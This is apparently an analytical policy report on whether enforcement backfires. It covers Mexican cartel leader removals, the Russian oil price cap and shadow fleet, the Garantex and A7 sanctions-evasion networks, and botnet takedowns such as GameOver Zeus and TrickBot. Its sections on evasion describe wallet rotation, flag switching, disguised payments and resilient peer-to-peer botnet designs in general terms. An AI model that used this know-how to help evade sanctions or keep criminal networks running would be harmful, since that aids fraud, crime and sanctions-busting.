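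The third mechanism is a loss of discipline among the local cells that move drugs for the cartel under orders from above. If the chain of command breaks, long-distance trafficking becomes hard to organise, and the cells may turn to kidnapping and extortion. Finally, the cartel may attack the state, either as a warning or in the hope that the government will blame a rival.

The timing of the deaths fits the first three mechanisms. Killings of young men rose soon after a leader was removed, as would be expected if gunmen were fighting each other, while deaths among other people in neighbouring municipalities rose only later, as discipline decayed. This evidence is indirect because death certificates do not record a motive. The team had too little data on attacks against the state to test the fourth mechanism.

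The third mechanism also depends on the leader having restrained his men. In Tijuana, one faction of the local cartel favoured kidnapping, while another wanted to concentrate on drugs. After police arrested the head of the kidnapping faction in January 2010, the other faction regained control and its leader curbed the kidnappings. A government that can choose which leader to remove may therefore be able to reduce harm to the public.

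### Other studies of the same drug war

Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, assembled historical data on where each cartel operated so that they could measure the effects of a capture throughout the captured leader's organisation's territory. Using monthly homicide figures and the differing dates of the captures, they found a large and sustained rise in homicides in the municipality of capture and a smaller but still significant rise elsewhere in the territory. They agree with Calderón's team that removing leaders increases violence, but find that the effect lasts longer and reaches further.

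Phillips (2015), in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, found instead that violence fell at first, then rose in the longer term as groups fragmented and new ones emerged to meet the demand for drugs. The early drop followed only arrests of mid-level leaders, not killings. For top leaders, Phillips also found no early drop, so the results contradict each other less than they seem to.

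A 2011 study by the economist Melissa Dell, summarised by Calderón's team, compared towns where the president's party, the PAN, narrowly won mayoral elections with towns where it narrowly lost. The federal government could probably intervene more effectively in towns with a PAN mayor. Chance largely decides very close elections, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be similar. Dell found more violence after the narrow wins. This comparison deals well with the possibility that governments send troops to places that are already becoming violent. But the study did not directly measure what the government did, so it is evidence about crackdowns in general, of which removing leaders was only one part.

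### Did the violence come first?

Alejandro Poiré and María Teresa Martínez argued in 2011 that critics of the strategy had reversed cause and effect. They said the government intervened where cartels were already fighting over territory and violence would have risen anyway. Poiré had an interest in this conclusion because he served as the president's security spokesman and later as interior minister, but the objection is serious.

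Synthetic controls partly rule out other explanations for the killings that follow a capture. If captures merely followed rising violence, homicides should have been rising faster in the municipalities where leaders were captured than in their synthetic controls before the capture, and Calderón and colleagues saw no such trend. But the method can't account for a quarrel that has not yet killed anyone. Suppose two factions of a cartel fall out, and one tells the police where to find the other's leader. The quarrel then causes both the capture and the killings that follow, but the method attributes all the killings to the capture.

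Drug enforcement in Colombia may also have contributed to the violence in Mexico. Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo argued in 2013 that Colombia's cocaine seizures after 2006 raised the drug's price, which gave Mexican cartels more reason to fight over routes to the United States.

### When leaders are hard to replace

Studies of insurgent and terrorist groups are more favourable to removing leaders. Johnston (2012) compared successful attempts to capture or kill insurgent leaders with failed ones. The comparison is good because the government tries to remove the leader in both cases, and luck often decides whether it succeeds. After a success, insurgencies were more likely to end and attacks tended to fall. Calderón et al. would have liked to use the same design but had no record of failed raids in Mexico. Price (2012) tracked how long terrorist groups survived and found that those that lost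 their leaders died out at a significantly higher rate.

These findings are also contested. Jordan (2009) found that losing a leader often prolonged the life of groups that would otherwise have dissolved, and David (2002) argued that Israel's targeted killings led to more Israeli deaths by provoking retaliation.

Price argues that the strategy works only if a group's success depends on its leader and the leader is hard to replace. He believes terrorist groups meet both conditions. Mexican cartels meet them less well. Most of their members join for money, so there are many candidates for the top post. Semi-autonomous cells also do much of the daily work, and they can keep earning for a while without instructions. Even if a cartel collapses, its customers still want drugs, so another group can profit by taking its place, whereas a terrorist group that collapses leaves no comparable market.

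A trafficking group's structure also affects how well it withstands arrests of lower-ranking members. *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (Manzi and Calderoni, 2026) tested this with MADTOR, an agent-based model built from a police investigation of a Naples trafficking group in the Camorra, the local mafia. The model simulates five years in which a group buys, packages and sells drugs, recruits members, manages its money and loses people to waves of arrests.

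The researchers compared three kinds of group. Efficient groups share information freely and coordinate closely, which helps them sell more but exposes them to the police. Secure groups recruit people they trust and keep members in separate compartments, which somewhat limits their scale and flexibility. The third kind falls between the two. The researchers varied the share of members arrested and the number and timing of arrest waves, and recorded whether the group survived, how many members it kept and how much it earned.

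In the simulation, efficient groups did better under light arrests. As arrests became heavier, secure groups gained a survival advantage, partly because their low profile delayed the arrests. Through this selection, heavy but incomplete arrests may leave a market with a larger share of secure groups. But the simulation does not show that arrests backfire, because outlasting an efficient group does not make a secure group stronger than it would have been without the arrests. The simulation was also calibrated to only one group in one city.

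### Sinaloa and Jalisco since 2024

Three recent operations show how differently organisations can react. On 25 July 2024 US authorities arrested Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada, a founder of the Sinaloa Cartel, at a US airport. According to InSight Crime's *The Sinaloa Cartel's Fractured Future* (2026), a son of his former partner Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán had allegedly lured him into a trap and handed him over. The son surrendered the same day. On 9 September fighting broke out across the city of Culiacán between the Chapitos, who follow El Chapo's sons, and the Mayiza, who follow Zambada's family.

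The Sinaloa Cartel's internal war killed more than 3,000 people in two years, according to Vanguardia's *Guerra interna del Cártel de Sinaloa no frena envío de fentanilo* (2026), and estimates of the number of missing range from 3,000 to 6,000. *Guerra por el Cártel de Sinaloa* (Tapia Sandoval, 2026) reports that the cartel had broken into four factions and more than 20 cells by July 2026. Neither the war nor the army's response noticeably reduced the flow of drugs. The military detained about 2,500 suspects and destroyed methamphetamine laboratories, but an International Crisis Group study found that it had not contained fentanyl exports, as reported in El Financiero's *Plan de seguridad en Sinaloa no frena tráfico de fentanilo* (2026).

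Commentators often cite the Sinaloa war as proof that the kingpin strategy causes violence, but it also illustrates Poiré and Martínez's objection. If the alleged betrayal happened, the cartel had split before US agents detained anybody. Zambada's family might well have gone to war over his kidnapping even if his captors had killed him themselves.

In the second operation, on 22 February 2026, Mexican forces killed Nemesio "El Mencho" Oseguera, head of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG). Within hours the group retaliated in more than 20 of Mexico's 32 states. *Beyond Kingpins* (Karamouzian, Bejarano-Romero and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 62 deaths and more than 252 roadblocks. Violent incidents nationwide rose more than tenfold that day and returned to their earlier level the next, according to Vision of Humanity's *Cartel fragmentation and Mexico's prospects for peace*.

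The killing of El Mencho, leader of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG), has not so far had the results seen in Sinaloa. He had kept unusually tight personal control, which should have made him hard to replace, but by March the group had reportedly settled on his stepson as successor, and it had not visibly split by September. In Jalisco, its home state, violent incidents involving criminal groups were 41% lower in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The operation may have had little to do with that fall. The CJNG has few rivals at home, so it can keep quiet there while soldiers are watching, and it has continued to fight in other states. There was also no sign of a lasting interruption to its trade. *Taking out cartel leaders doesn't reduce drug flows or violence* (Good Authority, 2026) cites early analysis suggesting that the killing was unlikely to disrupt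 cocaine flows.

The third case began as a side effect of the Sinaloa war. Fausto Isidro Meza Flores, "Chapo Isidro", led a separate group that backed the Mayiza. *El Chapo Isidro y Los Mayos* (Flores, 2026) describes how he expanded across northern Sinaloa while the larger factions wore each other down. On 20 November 2026, Mexican forces captured him and 15 of his men. Violence again spread across the state, and soldiers soon arrested eight more suspected members of his group, according to CBS News' *Capture of drug lord on FBI's most wanted list* (2026).

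Chapo Isidro's capture could help the Chapitos, who had been losing. Dittmar (2026), in *Chapo Isidro's Capture Shakes Up the Sinaloa Cartel War*, writes that the capture threatens the Mayiza's advantage. Arrests in 2025 had weakened the Chapitos and left only two of their leaders at large. The government has acted against both sides in turn, each time giving the other side an opportunity. Two weeks after the capture, it is too early to tell whether the Chapitos have gained anything.

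### More violence or a stronger adversary

The studies of Mexican traffickers mainly measure violence, which is a poor measure of an organisation's strength. Killings can rise because a cartel has lost strength and its rivals attack it. Removing a top leader probably harms the public by raising homicides nearby for at least six months, but there is much less evidence on whether it leaves traffickers stronger.

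Drug flows are closer to what the government wants to reduce. The political scientist Charles Brockett, whose work Good Authority summarises, found that large organisations in Colombia, Mexico and Guatemala broke up after losing their leaders, but trafficking either stayed at the same level or fell and then recovered. This report counts those outcomes as failure or temporary damage rather than backfiring, because nobody has shown that more drugs moved than would have moved otherwise.

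The answer also depends on who counts as the adversary. According to Crisis Group, the Zetas, once among Mexico's most powerful criminal groups, now survive mainly as splinters, so enforcement badly damaged that organisation. But Brookings (2019) notes that the equally aggressive CJNG rose after the Zetas' destruction. Estimates cited by Karamouzian and colleagues show the number of identifiable criminal groups in Mexico growing from about 98 in 2010 to about 198 in 2019, although such counts vary with the method and each group may be weaker than the cartel it came from.

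The CJNG is the best candidate for a true backfire. It formed in 2010 after Mexican forces killed a Sinaloa leader, Ignacio "Nacho" Coronel. Poiré and Martínez used Coronel's death as their example of a killing that did not multiply violence. Even if they were right about the violence, the CJNG later acquired rocket-propelled grenade launchers, shot down a military helicopter in 2015 and became one of the country's two dominant cartels. Good Authority also cites research by Gustavo Flores-Macías, who found that traffickers generally avoided violence until the army began targeting them, then bought military weapons and raised private armies.

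To show that removing Coronel backfired, a researcher would have to estimate how powerful western Mexico's traffickers would have become had he lived. That is difficult because the CJNG's rise also coincided with the decline of the Zetas and a growing trade in synthetic drugs, either of which could have helped it.

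## Sanctions on Russia: the tanker fleet and the Garantex exchange

Unlike drug enforcement, sanctions usually target trade that would otherwise be lawful, and they bind only people and companies within reach of the governments that impose them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments could not directly forbid an Indian refinery to buy Russian oil or a Moscow trader to swap roubles for cryptocurrency. But they could regulate many of the insurers, shipowners, banks and web hosts that such trade relied on. This approach works less well the more easily the target can do without those services.

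### How the price cap worked

On 5 December 2022 the European Union stopped importing most Russian crude oil by sea. On the same day the EU, the G7 countries and Australia put a price cap on the crude that Russia sold to other countries. Their shipowners, insurers, brokers and banks could handle a cargo only if the buyer had paid $60 a barrel or less. Caps on diesel and other oil products followed in February 2023.

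The cap had force because most tankers depended on Western services. Insurers based mainly in the countries behind the cap cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage against oil spills and other liabilities, and many ports turn away tankers without such cover. Enforcement relied on paperwork, and a shipowner who could not see the sales contract could accept a customer's signed statement that the price was under the cap.

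This left two ways to evade the price cap. A trader could misstate the price or hide part of it in the freight bill. Or Russia could find ships that used none of these services and sell the cargo at any price it could get.

Governments chose a cap over a complete ban because they feared that losing Russia's exports would raise the oil price. *Quantity restrictions and price discounts on Russian oil* (2022) compares the two approaches, using data on Russian oil fields and estimates of how strongly world supply and demand respond to price. Under either policy, some Russian fields stop producing. But a limit on quantity also raises the world price, which partly compensates Russia. In an invented example, Russia sells 5 million barrels a day at $80 and earns $400 million. If buyers pay 20% less for the same amount, it earns $320 million. If it instead loses 20% of its exports and the shortage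 raises the price to $88, it earns $352 million, and every importing country pays 10% more for its oil.

The study leaves out strategic behaviour by Russia, so it estimates what a discount would do if it held, not whether Russia could escape it.

### The fleet outside the cap

Russia escaped much of the effect of sanctions with the "shadow fleet", ageing tankers with opaque ownership that carry sanctioned oil outside Western insurance and oversight. Old ships suit this work because they are cheap, so an owner loses little if a government later blacklists one.

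According to the *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) from KSE Institute in Kyiv, 184 of the 285 tankers that carried Russian oil in October 2026 belonged to the shadow fleet, and 93% of those 184 were more than 15 years old. The shadow fleet carried 3.6 million of the 5.4 million barrels that Russia exported by sea each day, or about two-thirds. The institute's growth rates imply that a year earlier it carried about 3.3 million of 5.8 million, or 58%. The share of this oil covered by the price cap therefore fell from roughly 42% to 33%.

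Other trackers classify tankers differently but get similar results. In *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), Wickenden (2026) puts the share carried by tankers owned or insured in G7 and allied countries at 37%.

This business already existed when Russia turned to it. Tankers normally broadcast their position through a transponder, and crews who want to hide a loading or a transfer at sea switch it off. In *Charting the Uncharted*, Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues (2025) call this "dark shipping" and measure it with a machine-learning model that groups ships by similarity. They track crude from five countries under Western sanctions (Iran, Syria, North Korea, Venezuela and Russia) and estimate that dark ships moved 9.3 million tonnes a month between 2017 and 2023, a period mostly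 before the price cap.

They also describe this as nearly half of the world's seaborne crude exports, which is hard to reconcile with the tonnage. The world ships roughly 40 million barrels of crude a day, and 9.3 million tonnes a month is about 2.2 million barrels a day, or nearer 6%. The tonnage is probably the safer figure, although Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues had put it at 7.8 million in a draft four months earlier. Even the higher estimate, for five countries together, is well below what Russia's shadow fleet alone carried in October 2026. The two counts are based on different definitions, and the Russian one includes oil products, but the gap is large enough to suggest substantial growth.

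### Blacklists, false flags and warships

As the fleet grew, governments began to sanction individual tankers, but most of them have stayed in service. Wickenden found that sanctioned tankers carried 60% of Russia's seaborne oil in October 2026. These ships still need insurance and a flag, and they increasingly get both from Russia. KSE counted 78 shadow tankers with Russian insurance that month, 70 of them under sanctions.

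On the high seas, normally only the country where a ship is registered has authority over it. Other navies may inspect a ship that appears to have no nationality, and they may suspect this of a tanker flying the flag of a country that never registered it. In mid-June 2026, the British navy seized the tanker Smyrtos in the English Channel. The authorities have been trying to prove that its Cameroonian flag was false, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026).

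Shippers responded within weeks. According to FleetLeaks' *Russia Shifts Oil Exports to Sanctioned Tankers in September* (2026), the maritime analysis company Windward found that no falsely flagged tanker loaded Russian oil in July, August or September. The table compares October 2025 with October 2026. The first two rows use KSE's figures, and the rest use Wickenden's.

| Measure | October 2025 | October 2026 |
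|---|---|---|
| Oil on shadow tankers, million barrels a day | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Share of Russia's seaborne oil exports | 58% | 67% |
| Shadow tankers under false flags (end of month) | 112 | 40 |
| Shadow tankers delivering oil under the Russian flag | 20 | 62 |
| Russian flag's share of the shadow fleet's deliveries | 6% | 47% |

The move to the Russian flag had begun before the Smyrtos affair. CREA counted 107 tankers that had joined Russia's registry since January 2025, enlarging it by 36%, according to The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched to the Russian* (2026). Most were already under sanctions when they switched. Other tankers move between small registries. Since December 2025, 41 tankers have carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea. Twenty came from the registries of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 have already moved on, mainly to Russia.

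Pressure on the tanker fleet has displaced ships to the Russian flag, where they are harder to stop. European states now inspect and board tankers on the route from the Baltic, and Russian warships have begun to escort them, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026). Stopping a ship with a doubtful Cameroonian flag is a police matter, whereas stopping a Russian one under naval escort could start a military confrontation. However, Russia can no longer disown these ships, and it will be the responsible flag state if one of them spills its cargo.

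Shadow tankers could spill oil and harm people who have no part in the dispute. In October 2026, 68 of these tankers sailed from Russia's Baltic ports, and 96% of the 68 were over 15 years old.

### What the workaround cost Russia

The cap's designers wanted Russian oil to keep flowing while Russia earned less from it. By that standard, a fleet that delivers the oil at extra expense is at least a partial success. In his essay for the Kleinman Center, Fernández-Villaverde describes dark shipping as a market response to binding constraints rather than a marginal loophole, and his team finds that it softened the supply shocks that sanctions cause. Evasion therefore helped keep oil prices down, which the governments behind the cap also wanted. It helped China as well, whose industry used the discounted oil to raise output.

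Whether Russia earned less depends on the discount at which Urals, its main export blend, sells relative to a benchmark such as Brent. Urals sold on average about 3% below Brent in 2021, 24% below in 2023 and 16% below in 2024. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026), which uses International Energy Agency reports and a different North Sea benchmark, estimates that the discount has widened by about 19 percentage points since 2021. At a benchmark price of $80 and exports of 3.7 million barrels of crude a day, that increase costs Russia around $56 million a day, or $20 billion a year.

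The cap caused only part of this. The EU's embargo closed Russia's nearest large market, which would have forced Russia to offer discounts to more distant buyers even without a cap. *Bystander on the Fence* bases its main estimate on the embargo, using a model with parameters set to match real data from 2021, before the sanctions. In the model, an embargo like the real one lowers the sanctioned country's welfare by 1.5% when the sanctioning side acts alone. That figure is a rough guide, because the model's predicted discount and export volumes match the real ones only to an order of magnitude. Russia also recovers some of the lost money, because Russian companies manage the ships that carry 26% of the shadow fleet's oil and earn the freight charges.

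By late 2026 the cap was doing little to limit Russia's income. Wickenden estimates that seaborne crude earned Russia €352 million a day in October, the highest monthly figure since the series began in January 2022. That is roughly $100 a barrel. The main reason for the record was a spike in world oil prices. Russia would have earned at least as much that month without the cap, so the record is not evidence that the cap backfired.

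A stricter price cap would now have limited reach. Wickenden calculates that a fully enforced cap of $30 a barrel, with lower caps on oil products, would have cut October's seaborne oil revenue by 25%. With oil selling at around $100, applying such a cap to every cargo would cut revenue by about 70%. The 25% figure is consistent with a cap that reaches only the 37% of oil carried on Western-linked tankers, since 0.37 × 0.7 is about 0.26.

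The price cap is best described as a case of costly adaptation. It probably reduced Russia's income for several years without causing an oil shortage, though nobody has cleanly separated its effect on income from the embargo's. The strongest argument for calling it a backfire rests on Russia's capacity to export without Western help rather than on its income. That capacity is much larger than it was in 2022 and will blunt any future sanction that works through shipping or insurance. But Russia would probably have assembled some of its tanker fleet in response to the embargo alone, and the tankers that are already over 15 years old will need replacing before long.

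### Garantex after the 2022 sanctions

The second case is a much more direct attack on a single company, Garantex. Garantex was a cryptocurrency exchange, where customers trade ordinary money for digital currencies. It opened in 2019, registered in Estonia, but operated mostly in Moscow and St Petersburg. It lost its Estonian licence in February 2022, after supervisors found links to wallets used for crime, but kept serving customers.

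On 5 April 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Garantex. Over $100 million of the exchange's known transactions involved criminals and darknet markets, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia-Based Hydra, World’s Largest Darknet Market*. German police shut down the servers of Hydra, a darknet market, on the same day, but Garantex lost only the right to deal with Americans and any property within American reach. It kept its offices, staff and Russian customers.

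The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) of two Garantex administrators, Aleksej Besciokov and Aleksandr Mira Serda, alleges that the day after the designation, Besciokov told a hosting company he could no longer use American servers, then kept renting some anyway. It also alleges that Garantex posted videos teaching customers to route payments through third parties so that other exchanges would not block them.

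Garantex's most effective change was to its wallets, the accounts that hold digital currency. Every transaction appears on a public ledger, so analysts can label an address as belonging to Garantex, and other exchanges can refuse to deal with it. Prosecutors allege that from early 2023 the administrators moved the wallets holding USDT, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to new addresses every day. Any list of known addresses was therefore out of date almost as soon as somebody compiled it. In December 2023 an administrator wrote on Telegram that adding wallets to the US sanctions list was "a slow bureaucratic process that lags significantly behind Garantex's current business processes".

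Between April 2022 and May 2024, one American exchange unwittingly handled more than 5,470 transactions with Garantex, worth over $83 million. This was a small part of Garantex's business, which processed at least $96 billion from April 2019 onwards. The sanctions may well have reduced Garantex's American trade, but they also led it to hide its activity and did not reach its main market.

### The seizure and the move to Grinex

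On 6 March 2025 the US Secret Service seized three Garantex web domains, while German and Finnish police seized the servers. American authorities froze more than $26 million and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation*, already had earlier copies of the servers, including customer and accounting records. Besciokov was reportedly arrested in India soon afterwards.

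Coverage of Garantex's infrastructure was high, but coverage of its money was low, since $26 million was a little over half a day's business at the exchange's average rate. The people behind Garantex rebuilt, as the operators of many criminal computer networks do after a server seizure. A new exchange called Grinex, registered in Kyrgyzstan, opened in mid-March. Garantex moved its customers and funds there, according to a summary of the Treasury's findings by the law firm Willkie (2025).

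A new digital currency, A7A5, helped Garantex's operators stay in business. It is a stablecoin, meaning that its issuer promises to keep its value equal to that of an ordinary currency, in this case the rouble. Deposits at Promsvyazbank (PSB), a Russian bank with links to the defence industry, back it. A7A5 made the operators less dependent on USDT, whose issuer, Tether, had helped the investigators. The Insider reports that A7A5 launched in February 2025, some weeks before the seizure, so at least part of the replacement was ready before the police acted.

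Grinex appears larger than its predecessor, Garantex, based on published volumes. Garantex averaged about $1.4 billion a month over its life, based on the Justice Department's total. The Financial Times reported that $9.3 billion in A7A5 moved through Grinex in four months, or $2.3 billion a month. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis put total A7A5 volume at $51.17 billion by the end of July 2025, with a sharp rise after the Garantex takedown.

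These figures don't establish that the seizure made the operation bigger. Garantex's average includes its first years, when it was presumably small, so the later figure should be compared with Garantex's volume just before March 2025. Blockchain volume also counts every transfer, so the same million dollars passed back and forth ten times appears as ten million. Neither number measures profit or how much useful business customers did.

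On 14 August 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Garantex again, this time together with Grinex (Digital Policy Alert, *Department of the Treasury imposed sanctions on Garantex, Grinex, Executives*). It also sanctioned the company that created A7A5, and the State Department offered $5 million for information leading to Mira Serda's arrest (ICIJ, 2025). Britain acted against the same networks that month. Grinex kept trading, and by February 2026 the analysis firm Elliptic had traced more than $72 million in direct dealings between Grinex and Rapira, an exchange registered in Georgia with an office in Moscow (The Hacker News, 2026).

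A theft finally stopped Grinex. On 15 April 2026 somebody took about a billion roubles' worth of digital currency from it, and the next day it suspended all operations. Grinex hinted that Western intelligence agencies were responsible. ThaiCERT's *Crypto Platform Grinex Shuts Down After $13.7 Million Breach* (2026) reports that Chainalysis doubted this because the way the thieves moved the money did not look like the work of a state. The loss was about half of what the Americans had frozen a year earlier. Grinex may have been more fragile than its turnover suggested, and its backers may have needed it less because they had something larger by then.

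### A7 and the verdict on Garantex

The token is named after A7, a larger payment operation that PSB and Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan oligarch living in Russia, set up in late 2024. A7 helps Russian businesses pay for foreign trade through "subagents", companies in third countries that use false trade documents to make forbidden payments look ordinary. A7 put its own volume at 7.5 trillion roubles ($89.5 billion) as of January 2026, equal to about 13% of Russia's foreign trade in 2025, according to The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026). A7 has reason to exaggerate because it sells sanctions evasion, and the same article gives a much lower figure of more than $17 billion for payments through the subagents between January 2025 and June 2026.

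The EU sanctioned several people and companies connected with A7 in July 2026. At the start of October the US Treasury designated the network a significant transnational criminal organisation and proposed to ban certain transfers involving its subagents. Two months later it is too early to tell how much these measures have hurt the network. The subagents are scattered across several countries and new ones are presumably easy to set up, so the effect depends heavily on whether banks in those countries cooperate.

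Garantex adapted to the 2022 designation by becoming harder to track. The cost of doing so does not appear in prosecutors' documents, and nobody has shown that the sanctions made the exchange grow. After the 2025 seizure, its operators recovered within about ten days and kept the successor running for 13 months. The seizure would count as a backfire only if it had caused the rise of A7, which was already under way. A7 looks much more like a response to the wider sanctions on Russia's banks, which left thousands of ordinary importers needing a way to pay. The seizure put one administrator in custody, and the server records may still help investigators.

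### What sanctions-busters leave behind

Both workarounds could outlast the sanctions that prompted them. In a 2005 study of the international sanctions on Yugoslavia between 1992 and 1995, the political scientist Peter Andreas examined how sanctions can spread crime in the target country and its neighbours, while they are in force and after they end.

A government under embargo needs smugglers to bring in what it can no longer buy openly. The smugglers need officials who will let the goods through, and both sides profit. Traders and officials in neighbouring states join in because the goods cross their borders. When the embargo ends, the people still know each other and the routes still work. According to a summary by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in The Dish's *The Problem With Sanctions* (2009), such networks can persist after the sanctions end and contribute to public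 corruption.

The embargo's contribution to later organised crime in the Balkans is hard to isolate, because war and the collapse of the Yugoslav state would have encouraged smuggling anyway. Andreas began to separate the causes by comparing Yugoslavia with other cases, including Croatia, which was under an arms embargo but not general trade sanctions. The comparison is suggestive, but Croatia differed from Serbia in many other ways. Most of the harm he describes fell on the societies involved, so it is mainly harm to bystanders rather than backfire.

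Of everything Russia and its partners have built, the ships will probably matter least in the long run, since most are near the end of their working lives and would be of little use to an honest owner. The registry, the Russian insurers, and the Chinese and Russian companies that manage 65% of the fleet's trade can switch to newer tankers. If sanctions end, though, most of this business could become legal, and Russian exporters might well go back to cheaper Western services.

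A7 resembles the Yugoslav networks more closely, because its main skill is disguising payments, and people other than Russian importers will pay for that. The US Treasury says that Iran's central bank and Revolutionary Guard, Hamas, and cybercriminals have used it. One subagent received nearly $140 million while working with participants in Iran's shadow fleet. If that account is right, sanctions on Russia helped create a service that now strengthens other adversaries of the sanctioning governments, and those customers would still want it after peace in Ukraine.

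## Botnet takedowns: GameOver Zeus, TrickBot and Emotet

After police seized Garantex's servers, the exchange's staff and customers remained and soon had a successor to use. Defenders face the same problem with botnets, which are groups of computers, sometimes more than a million, infected with malicious software that lets one operator control them without their owners' knowledge. The operator may use the computers to steal bank passwords, send spam, flood websites with traffic or install other criminals' software for a fee.

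Nobody can visit every infected computer, so police and security companies usually attack the system a botnet's operator uses to send orders. The results are easier to measure than those of a drug seizure, because researchers can often count infected computers or attacks before and after the takedown.

### How operators keep control

In the simplest design, each infected computer, or bot, regularly contacts a command server for instructions. Bots usually find the server through a domain name, which the operator can point to a new machine if the old one fails. A defender who gains control of the name can instead point it at a sinkhole, a server that sends no instructions and records which computers connect. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) recounts that defenders did this in 2009 to Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 computers. Its operators evaded a full takedown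 by bribing a registrar, a company that registers domain names, to give the names back.

Operators can protect themselves by running several servers. Andriesse's *Anatomy of a Massive P2P Botnet Takedown* explains that the bots switch to another server when one goes down. A peer-to-peer botnet has no central command server. Instead, each bot keeps a list of some of the others and exchanges orders and updates with them. Some of these botnets still use servers to collect stolen data, but seizing those achieves little, because the operator can use the peer network to direct the bots to replacements.

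Bots in a peer-to-peer botnet have to cooperate, but they have no secure way to check that a neighbour is genuine, according to *SoK* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013). This weakness lets a defender join the network and replace the entries in the bots' lists of neighbours with sinkhole addresses, which is known as poisoning.

It is also hard to tell how much of a peer-to-peer botnet a defender has reached. Rossow and colleagues counted bots in two ways. They asked each bot they could contact for its list of other bots and followed the entries, and they placed their own machines in the networks and recorded which bots contacted them. The first method could give a total 100 times too small, partly because many bots sit behind home routers or firewalls that block incoming connections. A defender who relied on that count might believe a takedown had reached the whole botnet when it had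 reached only 1%.

A long life does not prove that a botnet is resilient, though. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived peer-to-peer families in the study, but the researchers judged it fairly easy to sinkhole.

### GameOver Zeus

Zeus, a family of programs that steal banking passwords, has circulated since at least 2007. Early versions relied on command servers, which security researchers learned to track and block. In September 2011 a peer-to-peer version appeared, apparently to withstand this blocking, according to Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues in *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here*. It became known as GameOver Zeus.

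The new botnet had several layers. Bots passed orders and updates to one another, and some acted as proxies, relaying stolen data to the operators through further servers. As a backup, bots that lost touch with their peers calculated a fresh set of 1,000 domain names each week and tried to contact them, according to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit group that helps victims of infections. The operators could do the same calculation, so they needed to register only one of those names to regain contact.

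By 2014 GameOver Zeus had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers and caused losses of more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. Years of blocking individual servers had probably pushed the operators to adopt a design that was much harder to attack. This is good evidence that the blocking hardened the botnet but weaker evidence that it backfired, because the operators might have stolen just as much with the old design if nobody had blocked it.

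#### The attempts that failed

Defenders attacked the peer network more than once before 2014. Rossow and colleagues found that the bots automatically blocked sinkholes that contacted them too aggressively. They also found that several peer-to-peer botnets could use backup channels to recover from initially successful attacks.

In a takedown attempt in January 2013, the researchers took over about 99% of the bots but overlooked a second layer of control, according to a 2017 article in Wired. Within two weeks the operators had used that layer to send out a software update and recover the network. Early in 2014 they added a component that made the software harder to remove from an infected machine, SecurityWeek (2014) reported.

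#### The operation of 2014

The next attempt followed months of technical analysis, investigation and legal drafting, according to *GameOver* (2014) by CrowdStrike, one of the companies involved. It began on Friday 30 May, and the US government announced it the following Monday.

Slides by three people who worked on the case, Sandee, Werner and Peterson (2015), in *Gameover Zeus*, set out how the team dealt with each layer:

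- **Peers.** The team poisoned the bots' lists, which stopped updates from spreading between them. The bots could still send stolen data and receive commands through the proxies.
- **Proxies.** Each bot kept a list of up to 20 proxies and changed to a new one only when its current proxy, or the server behind it, became unreachable. Poisoning this list was therefore useless until internet service providers helped to force a switch.
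- **Backup domains.** The team worked out how the bots calculated the names and pointed them at its own server. The registries for five American-run endings, including .com and .org, cooperated voluntarily or under a court order. The court also ordered service providers to block connections to the backup names ending in .ru.

Police seized servers in 11 countries as part of the same effort, according to Britain's National Crime Agency (2014), which took part. In a parallel action, investigators seized the servers behind CryptoLocker, ransomware that GameOver Zeus had helped spread and that had infected more than 234,000 computers. The court order also let the FBI collect the addresses of infected computers that contacted the substitute servers, so that national response teams and companies could help the owners remove the malware.

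On 10 July, about six weeks later, researchers found a new version in spam email. It no longer used a peer-to-peer network and relied instead on domain names generated by an algorithm, which made it easier to block. In early counts, it was on thousands of computers rather than hundreds of thousands. The spam reportedly came from Cutwail, a separate botnet that had usually delivered the old version and was still running.

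The operation did lasting damage to GameOver Zeus, and the version that came back was smaller and technically weaker. The operation probably had less effect on bank theft as a whole. Prosecutors charged an alleged administrator, Evgeniy Bogachev, but he was in Russia and out of their reach. Other banking malware, such as Dyre and Dridex, spread widely over the following year.

### TrickBot, Emotet and the surviving ally

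TrickBot and Emotet both began as programs for stealing bank details, and both later delivered malware for other criminals. Emotet spread through convincing emails with infected attachments and often installed TrickBot on the computers it reached, which made TrickBot's operators its customers. TrickBot in turn gave ransomware gangs a way into companies and hospitals.

On 22 September 2020 and again on 1 October, somebody sent TrickBot's bots a false configuration that cut them off from their command servers. US officials later told reporters that Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, had done this to keep TrickBot from interfering with the November presidential election.

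Microsoft was preparing its own action, apparently without coordinating with Cyber Command, because it feared that ransomware might lock up voter rolls or the systems that report election results. In October it obtained an order from a federal court in Virginia to disable TrickBot's servers in the United States, and it worked with telecommunications companies elsewhere. Microsoft disabled 62 of the 69 servers it first identified. The operators added 59 new servers, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those within days. In total, it disabled 120 of 128 servers, or 94%.

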